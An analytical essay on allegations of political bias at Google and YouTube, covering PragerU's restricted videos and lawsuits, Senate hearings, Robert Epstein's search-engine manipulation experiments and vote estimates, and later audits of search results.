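A restricted video stays on YouTube, but people who have turned on Restricted Mode, a filter for mature content, can't see it. Prager said that no school or library could show such videos, which is true only of schools and libraries that use the filter. About 1.5 per cent of YouTube's users had the filter on. Bhatia replied that the videos Cruz had asked about, including the one on the Ten Commandments, dealt with subjects such as murder and rape (Binion, 2019, *Dennis Prager, Who Boasts 1 Billion Video Views a Year, Decries YouTube*).

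Other channels had larger shares of their videos restricted than PragerU did. In a letter to the subcommittee, DelBianco (2019), the president of NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, gave the share as 12 per cent for PragerU, 24 for the History Channel, 46 for the left-wing news programme *Democracy Now*, 54 for the satirical *Daily Show* and 71 for The Young Turks, another left-wing channel. Techdirt's *Dennis Prager Peddles Complete Nonsense About 'Google Censorship' In The WSJ* (2019) also lists Vox at 28 per cent and BuzzFeed at 40, but Stephen Colbert at only 13 and The Huffington Post at 14.

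The 12 per cent figure covers all of PragerU's videos. Prager's own numbers cover only the five-minute videos and give 17.5 per cent (56 of 320), which is higher than the figures for Colbert and The Huffington Post but far lower than that for The Young Turks.

These comparisons make it hard to believe that YouTube used the filter only against conservatives. They are weaker evidence that it treated PragerU fairly, because a comedy show full of swearing ought to have more videos restricted than a series of short lectures. A fair test would compare how YouTube classified conservative and liberal videos on the same subject and in similar language, but none of these figures make that comparison. DelBianco, who was arguing against new regulation, acknowledged that some anecdotes of anti-conservative bias were "provably true".

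### Suppression without removal

Tripodi's test of availability misses ways a platform can limit a video's audience without deleting it. The platform can rank the video lower, stop recommending it, hide it behind a filter or remove its advertising. Bhatia confirmed in his written testimony that YouTube reduced the spread of "borderline content", videos that come close to breaking its rules, and withdrew advertising from videos that did not meet its advertisers' guidelines. He called withdrawing advertising a business decision and "not an act of censorship".

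Such measures can greatly reduce an audience. Haroon and colleagues cite an estimate that recommendations account for more than 70 per cent of what people watch on YouTube, so a video that the site stops recommending could lose most of its potential viewers. Ranking can have a similar effect on Google Search, because someone who reads only the top few results, as one of Tripodi's interviewees did, won't see a page on the second screen.

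YouTube tells creators that its recommendation system has no information about which videos carry advertisements, though a video with violent or graphic content can lose both its advertising and some of its recommendations. A producer who loses advertising income has less money to make the next video, even if the audience stays the same.

Tripodi answered that freedom of speech "does not guarantee the right to captivate a large audience" or to profit from one, and she described the complaints as a grievance against the free market. Her point about constitutional rights is sound, but Cruz was accusing Google of favouring one side, which a company can do without violating anyone's constitutional rights. Her argument shows that Google has no duty to promote PragerU, but not that it applied its rules evenly.

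Tripodi answered that charge by saying that if YouTube had removed or demonetised conservative videos, it was because they broke the company's terms of service. She offered no evidence from individual decisions, and Bhatia himself said that the moderation systems sometimes made mistakes, which creators could appeal.

### What the courts decided

PragerU sued YouTube and Google in 2017, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it on 26 February 2020. The opinion, *Prager University v. Google LLC* on FindLaw, largely agrees with Tripodi on the law. The First Amendment restrains only the government, and hosting other people's speech does not make a company part of the government, however large it is. PragerU relied on a 1946 case about a company that owned an entire town, but the judges rejected the comparison because YouTube doesn't run a town's services. They accepted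 that YouTube "may be a paradigmatic public square on the Internet", a description Tripodi had rejected, but said this didn't change the result.

PragerU also accused YouTube of false advertising for presenting itself as open to all voices. The court held that statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" were too vague to count as factual claims, and that explanations of Restricted Mode were not advertisements.

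The court upheld the dismissal of PragerU's case before trial because the complaint would fail legally even if its factual allegations were true. It did not decide whether YouTube was biased, so the ruling is not evidence that YouTube treated conservative videos fairly.

In December 2022, a state appeals court rejected a second suit, brought under California law. It held that Section 230 protected YouTube's decisions about who could see the videos and whether they carried advertising, including decisions made by algorithms. The court left room for claims that a platform had broken a specific promise in a contract, but found no such promise to PragerU. This ruling, too, did not decide whether YouTube was biased. Goldman (2022), a law professor, argues in *Prager’s Lawsuit Over Biased Content Moderation Decisively Fails Again*, an openly hostile account of the case, that PragerU's suits strengthened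 the platforms' legal right to moderate.

### Cruz's charge in 2025

In 2019 Cruz accused Google of choosing to silence conservatives. On 29 October 2025 he chaired a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on "jawboning", or officials using pressure rather than law to get a company to do what they want. This time he said that the Biden administration had bullied Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, into censoring Americans (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

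Both companies confirmed part of this. Neil Potts, who had represented Facebook at the April 2019 hearing, said senior officials had pressed Meta for months to remove material about Covid, and that the pressure was wrong. Markham Erickson of Google said officials had also pressed his company to remove Covid videos from YouTube, but that it had made its own decisions and sometimes refused. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted senators to look instead at the Trump administration's communications regulator, Brendan Carr, whom Democrats accused of threatening television networks over their programmes.

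Tripodi's private-company argument is a much weaker reply to this charge. PragerU lost its federal case because it could not show that the government was involved in YouTube's decisions. If an official's threats caused a company to remove a video, the government would be involved, and the First Amendment could apply. However, the 2025 accusation concerned the removal of particular posts and videos, and the testimony from Google and Meta did not support Cruz's older claim that Google slanted its search rankings against conservatives.

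## Where did Tripodi and Robert Epstein disagree, and whose account has held up?

Tripodi attributed slanted search results to searchers and media producers, while Epstein attributed them to Google. Later research supports Epstein's finding that a biased ranking can change people's minds, but nobody has substantiated his estimate that it moved millions of votes in 2016. The research also supports Tripodi's emphasis on users' choices, although what people click seems to matter more than what they type.

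Epstein objected to Google's power over everything people see, whichever political side benefits. He describes himself as centre-left and supported Clinton in 2016. In a series of posts that his institute, AIBRT, collected as *EPSTEIN TWEETSTORM* (2019), he listed surveillance, censorship and invisible manipulation as the company's three threats to humanity.

The two witnesses agreed that people trust Google too much. Tripodi had seen this trust among the Republicans she interviewed. In *Taming Big Tech*, Epstein (2018) argued that search results sway undecided voters more than newspapers or television do, because people think the results come from an objective computer program.

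### How the experiments worked

Epstein's evidence began with the search engine manipulation effect (SEME), his name for the shift in undecided voters' preferences when a ranking favours one candidate. He and Ronald Robertson, then his colleague, published the main experiments in 2015. They followed these steps:

1. Reviewers rate a set of real web pages by how strongly each favours one candidate or the other.
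2. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and say whom they would vote for.
3. The researchers randomly divide them into three groups, and everyone looks for information on a mock search engine.
4. All three groups can open the same pages, but in a different order. Pages favouring the first candidate are at the top for one group, pages favouring the second are at the top for another, and the third group gets a balanced order.
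5. Participants say again whom they would vote for.

Only the order differs, so if the groups' preferences change differently, the researchers can attribute that to the ranking. They reported shifts of 20 per cent or more, and up to 80 per cent in some demographic groups.

The percentages in the 2015 paper are relative to a candidate's initial support. If 50 out of 100 undecided people lean towards a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, this counts as a 20 per cent shift, although only 10 per cent of the whole group moved. The first experiments also asked Americans about an Australian election, and people who know little about the candidates are probably easier to persuade than Americans choosing between Clinton and Trump.

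The size of the effect is therefore disputed. AlgorithmWatch's *Watching the watchers*, a critique of the 2015 paper, put the individual effects in that paper's most realistic study at 2 to 4 per cent, which it said would still matter in a close American election.

The effect itself has more support. Researchers have partly or fully reproduced it many times, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication by Epstein's own team. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, in which the 8.6 per cent who noticed the bias shifted even further towards the favoured candidate, so noticing bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it.

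*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports a separate test in which American adults saw up to ten search results, in either the most or the least biased order, and gave their opinions before and after. The bias of the ranking helped predict how far opinions moved, but only among people who clicked through to the articles. This suggests that a ranking persuades mainly by influencing what people read.

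### From the laboratory to 2.6 million votes

Epstein claimed that pro-Clinton bias in Google's results had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Clinton in the 2016 election. Evidence that biased rankings can persuade people doesn't establish that Google's actual rankings were biased, or how many voters they persuaded.

To study real rankings, Epstein's team recruited 95 people in 24 states and installed an add-on in their Firefox browsers that saved the first page of results whenever they searched for certain election terms on Google, Bing or Yahoo. Between May and November 2016, the team collected 13,207 searches and the 98,044 web pages the results linked to. Online workers then rated how strongly each page favoured Clinton or Trump. In the last weeks before the election, the results favoured Clinton on average in all ten first-page positions.

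Lucas (2019), in *4 Things to Know About Trump’s New Voter Fraud Claim*, quotes the team's 2017 report, which says Epstein had extrapolated the estimate of 2.6 million votes from the mathematics of the 2015 experiments, in articles that began appearing in February 2016. The add-on sent its first data that May, and the team did not start rating pages until after the election. So the figure seems to have been a prediction based on an assumed bias, since the monitoring project could not yet have measured one.

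The simplest such estimate multiplies the number of undecided voters by the share that the ranking is assumed to sway. The invented numbers below show how much the result depends on those assumptions.

| Undecided voters (invented) | Assumed shift | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20% of all of them | 2 million |
| 10 million, half already leaning towards the candidate | 20% increase in that half | 1 million |
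| 10 million | 3% of all of them | 300,000 |
| 5 million | 3% of all of them | 150,000 |

The largest estimate is more than thirteen times the smallest, though all four are based on the assumption that results favoured the same candidate. A real estimate would also have to account for how many undecided voters searched for election news at all and how strong the bias was, since the experimenters deliberately put one side's pages at the top.

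The meaning of a "shifted" vote is also unclear. Clinton won the popular vote by 2,864,974, and according to the 2017 report, her margin "might have been negligible" without the bias. That conclusion comes from subtracting the 2.6 million votes from her lead once. But if those voters would otherwise have chosen Trump, each changed the margin by two votes, and Trump would have won the popular vote comfortably without the bias.

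Epstein put the upper limit at 10.4 million votes. He said the total depended on how aggressively Google had used other techniques, such as search suggestions, which his add-on did not record. In *Americas Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2024), his written testimony for a hearing in Texas, he said Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes that year. In both elections the upper figure is about four times the lower, which suggests a fixed multiplier more than separate measurements.

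### Did fixing the queries spoil the research?

In her July statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Tripodi objected that Epstein had decided in advance what people would search for, which she called a "methodological error."

This is a weak criticism of the SEME experiments. To test whether order affects opinion, researchers need to keep everything else the same, including the query. If participants had typed their own queries and received different pages, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the ranking from that of the pages. People who choose their own queries still see the results in some order, and that order could influence them too.

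The objection matters more for the 2016 monitoring, which was supposed to show what real people saw. Epstein wrote that his team gave participants a list of 500 election-related search terms, and that the add-on saved results only when someone searched for one of them. Participants chose which terms to use and when. The team later cut the list to 250, mostly by removing terms that independent raters thought favoured one candidate.

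The project was therefore less controlled than Tripodi implied by describing it as an experiment, but it did not capture people's ordinary searches, so it would have missed the rare, loaded phrases that she considered important. But Epstein reported that participants' search terms leaned slightly towards Trump, while the results leaned towards Clinton. If the ratings were sound, slanted search terms can't easily explain why the results leaned towards Clinton.

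### Trump, Clinton and the critics

The estimate became famous on 19 August 2019, when Trump tweeted that Google had "manipulated from 2.6 million to 16 million votes" for Hillary Clinton. Clinton replied that the "debunked study" was based on 21 undecided voters.

Epstein corrected both Trump and Clinton the next day. He wrote that he had never said Google deliberately manipulated the election, and that his upper limit was 10.4 million votes, not 16 million. Trump may have confused that figure with Epstein's separate warning to the senators that technology companies could shift 15 million votes in 2020. Epstein called Clinton's tweet "shameful" and pointed to the thousands of searches and web pages he had preserved.

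Clinton's figure was misleading because the 21 undecided voters were only part of the group of 95. But 95 people is still a small sample, and recording thousands of their searches doesn't make them representative of the country. Epstein told Lucas that the probability of the bias being due to chance was less than one in 1,000, and that more participants would have improved the finding only marginally. That calculation deals with random variation but doesn't correct for a sample made up of Firefox users who answered Facebook advertisements and agreed to secret monitoring.

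Kruzel (2019) gathered further criticisms in a PolitiFact fact-check, *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*. Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School said that the researchers had no definition of bias and had simply asked random people whether a page of results was biased. According to Epstein, the raters scored each linked page separately, and he then combined their scores with each page's position in the results. This method is clearer than the one Singel described, but it measures which candidate a page helps, so an accurate story about a Trump scandal could count as pro-Clinton.

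That leaves the possibility that the tilt reflected the news coverage available to Google. In its sympathetic article *study shows google was biased toward clinton*, even the conservative outlet Blaze Media considered media bias a more probable cause than Google's programming. Epstein dismissed the idea that the tilt arose naturally, because Google can adjust its results however it likes. That shows the company could have removed the tilt, but not that it created it. He also argued that the source doesn't matter, since a slanted ranking shifts votes regardless. This is a reasonable argument for regulating search engines, but it doesn't support Cruz's charge that Google chose to silence conservatives.

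Singel also criticised Epstein for excluding Gmail users. Their Google results were almost unbiased, with about a sixth of the tilt other participants saw. Epstein suspected Google had identified them through their email and sent them neutral results. But he had recruited only a few Gmail users, so their results could have differed by chance. Most people who answered his advertisements used Gmail, so the people he excluded may have been more typical than those he kept.

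Nicholas Diakopoulos, who worked on the 2018 midterms study that found the mainstreaming effect, told Kruzel that the 2017 report did not give enough information to judge the vote estimate. Kruzel asked Epstein for the formula and assumptions but got no reply. This is the most serious criticism, because nobody can check the estimate without the formula and assumptions.

Epstein's accounts also conflict with each other. In his AIBRT posts, he wrote that the bias was "absent" on Bing and Yahoo. But in his 2018 essay, he said he had discarded the Bing data because all of it came from Gmail users, and that the bias on Google was more than twice as large as on Yahoo, which means Yahoo was biased too.

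### What Google showed real users

Robertson, who co-authored both the 2015 experiments and the 2017 report, later led larger studies of what Google shows people. The first was *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018). After Trump's inauguration, 187 people installed a browser extension that collected their search results. The researchers scored each website by whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share it on Twitter.

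Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so giving more weight to the top results moved the average to the right. We would expect the opposite if Google were using its ranking to promote left-leaning sites. But the study doesn't directly contradict Epstein's data, because it began after the 2016 election and scored each site's audience, while his raters judged what each page said about the candidates.

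Robertson's next study appeared in *Nature* in 2023. Stening (2023) reports in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan* that it covered 102,114 pages of Google results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 pages from 418 people in 2020. Unlike Epstein's add-on, the study's extension did not depend on a list of approved queries. The researchers compared the news sites Google showed people with those they clicked in the results and those they visited anywhere on the web.

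An earlier version, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022), found that people's choices were more partisan than their search results in both 2018 and 2020. Each site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it, to +1, if only Republicans did. In 2018, the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.062 in what Google showed them, 0.106 in what they clicked and 0.206 in everything they visited. In 2020, the gaps were 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134.

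The findings partly support Tripodi. The wording of people's queries was related to the lean of their results. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the queries. However, the gaps in what people saw were far too small to fit her statement that ideological divisions "create multiple internets". Strong Republicans also clicked on more right-leaning sources than independents did, even after the researchers accounted for queries, so wording alone did not explain their choices.

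The study doesn't settle Epstein's claim, because it mainly compared what Google showed to different groups. He had reported that every group saw results favouring Clinton, and a tilt shared by everyone would produce no gap between Republicans and Democrats. The average source Google showed was slightly on the Democratic side of zero on the study's scale. But Robertson and colleagues warn that zero doesn't mean politically neutral, so that score is not evidence of left-wing bias.

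### The left-leaning results of 2024

Search results from the 2024 election provide more direct evidence about the overall balance. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, used automated browsers in several states to collect 305,901 results from Google and Bing. They searched monthly from June and then daily from 23 October to 10 November, with a three-day gap. They used the candidates' names, with and without "elections", and neutral phrases such as "elections united states".

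About half of the media sources leaned left, and 15 to 35 per cent leaned right. Of the ten news sites that appeared most often, only Fox News leaned right. These figures fit the conservative complaint that right-leaning outlets are less visible on Google, but they don't show that anyone at the company intended this.

The researchers classified whole outlets and did not check whether individual articles favoured or criticised a candidate. They also counted any outlet to the left of centre as left-leaning, including *The New York Times* and CNN. They suggest that search engines may have treated some prominent right-leaning outlets as less reliable because of controversies over their coverage of the 2020 election. A ranking system that rewards reliability could then produce a left-leaning list without using political leaning as a factor, although critics could still dispute how reliability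 is judged. Bing's results also leaned left, which suggests that the cause is not specific to Google.

The wording of the query still made a difference. Compared with neutral searches in the monthly data, searches for Republican candidates raised the odds of a right-leaning source by about two-thirds in Google's main results and roughly tripled them in its separate block of news stories. Tripodi would expect this, but Poudel and Weninger seemed to find the opposite when they added "Trump" to searches about disputed issues. Left-leaning sources outnumbered right-leaning ones whichever candidate the query named.

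Tripodi's objection to Epstein also applies to Makhortykh and colleagues, because they chose the queries themselves and used only a handful. They recommend that future audits add more slanted queries. Their figures cover plain searches about the election on Google and Bing, and voters who searched in their own words may have seen different results.

### Opening Google's index

Epstein told the senators in 2019 that Congress should declare Google's index a public commons. Other companies could then build their own search engines on it and rank the pages differently, so no single company would control what most people see. This was his main remedy, and it did not depend on proving that Google favoured one party. He also proposed a permanent, large-scale version of his 2016 monitoring system.

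An American court has since taken a small step towards the first idea. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some data with qualified competitors. They would get a one-time copy of part of the index, including the addresses of web pages and when Google last visited them, along with some data on how people use the search engine. Google would also have to supply them with search results for up to five years. The company appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data-sharing requirements in the meantime.

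The order falls well short of a public commons, because only approved competitors would get the data and Google would keep the signals it uses to judge the quality of pages. The order was meant to restore competition, and the judge did not rule on political bias. More competition would reduce the power that worried Epstein, but it might not change the political balance of the results much, because Bing has its own index and ranking system and its results also leaned left in 2024.
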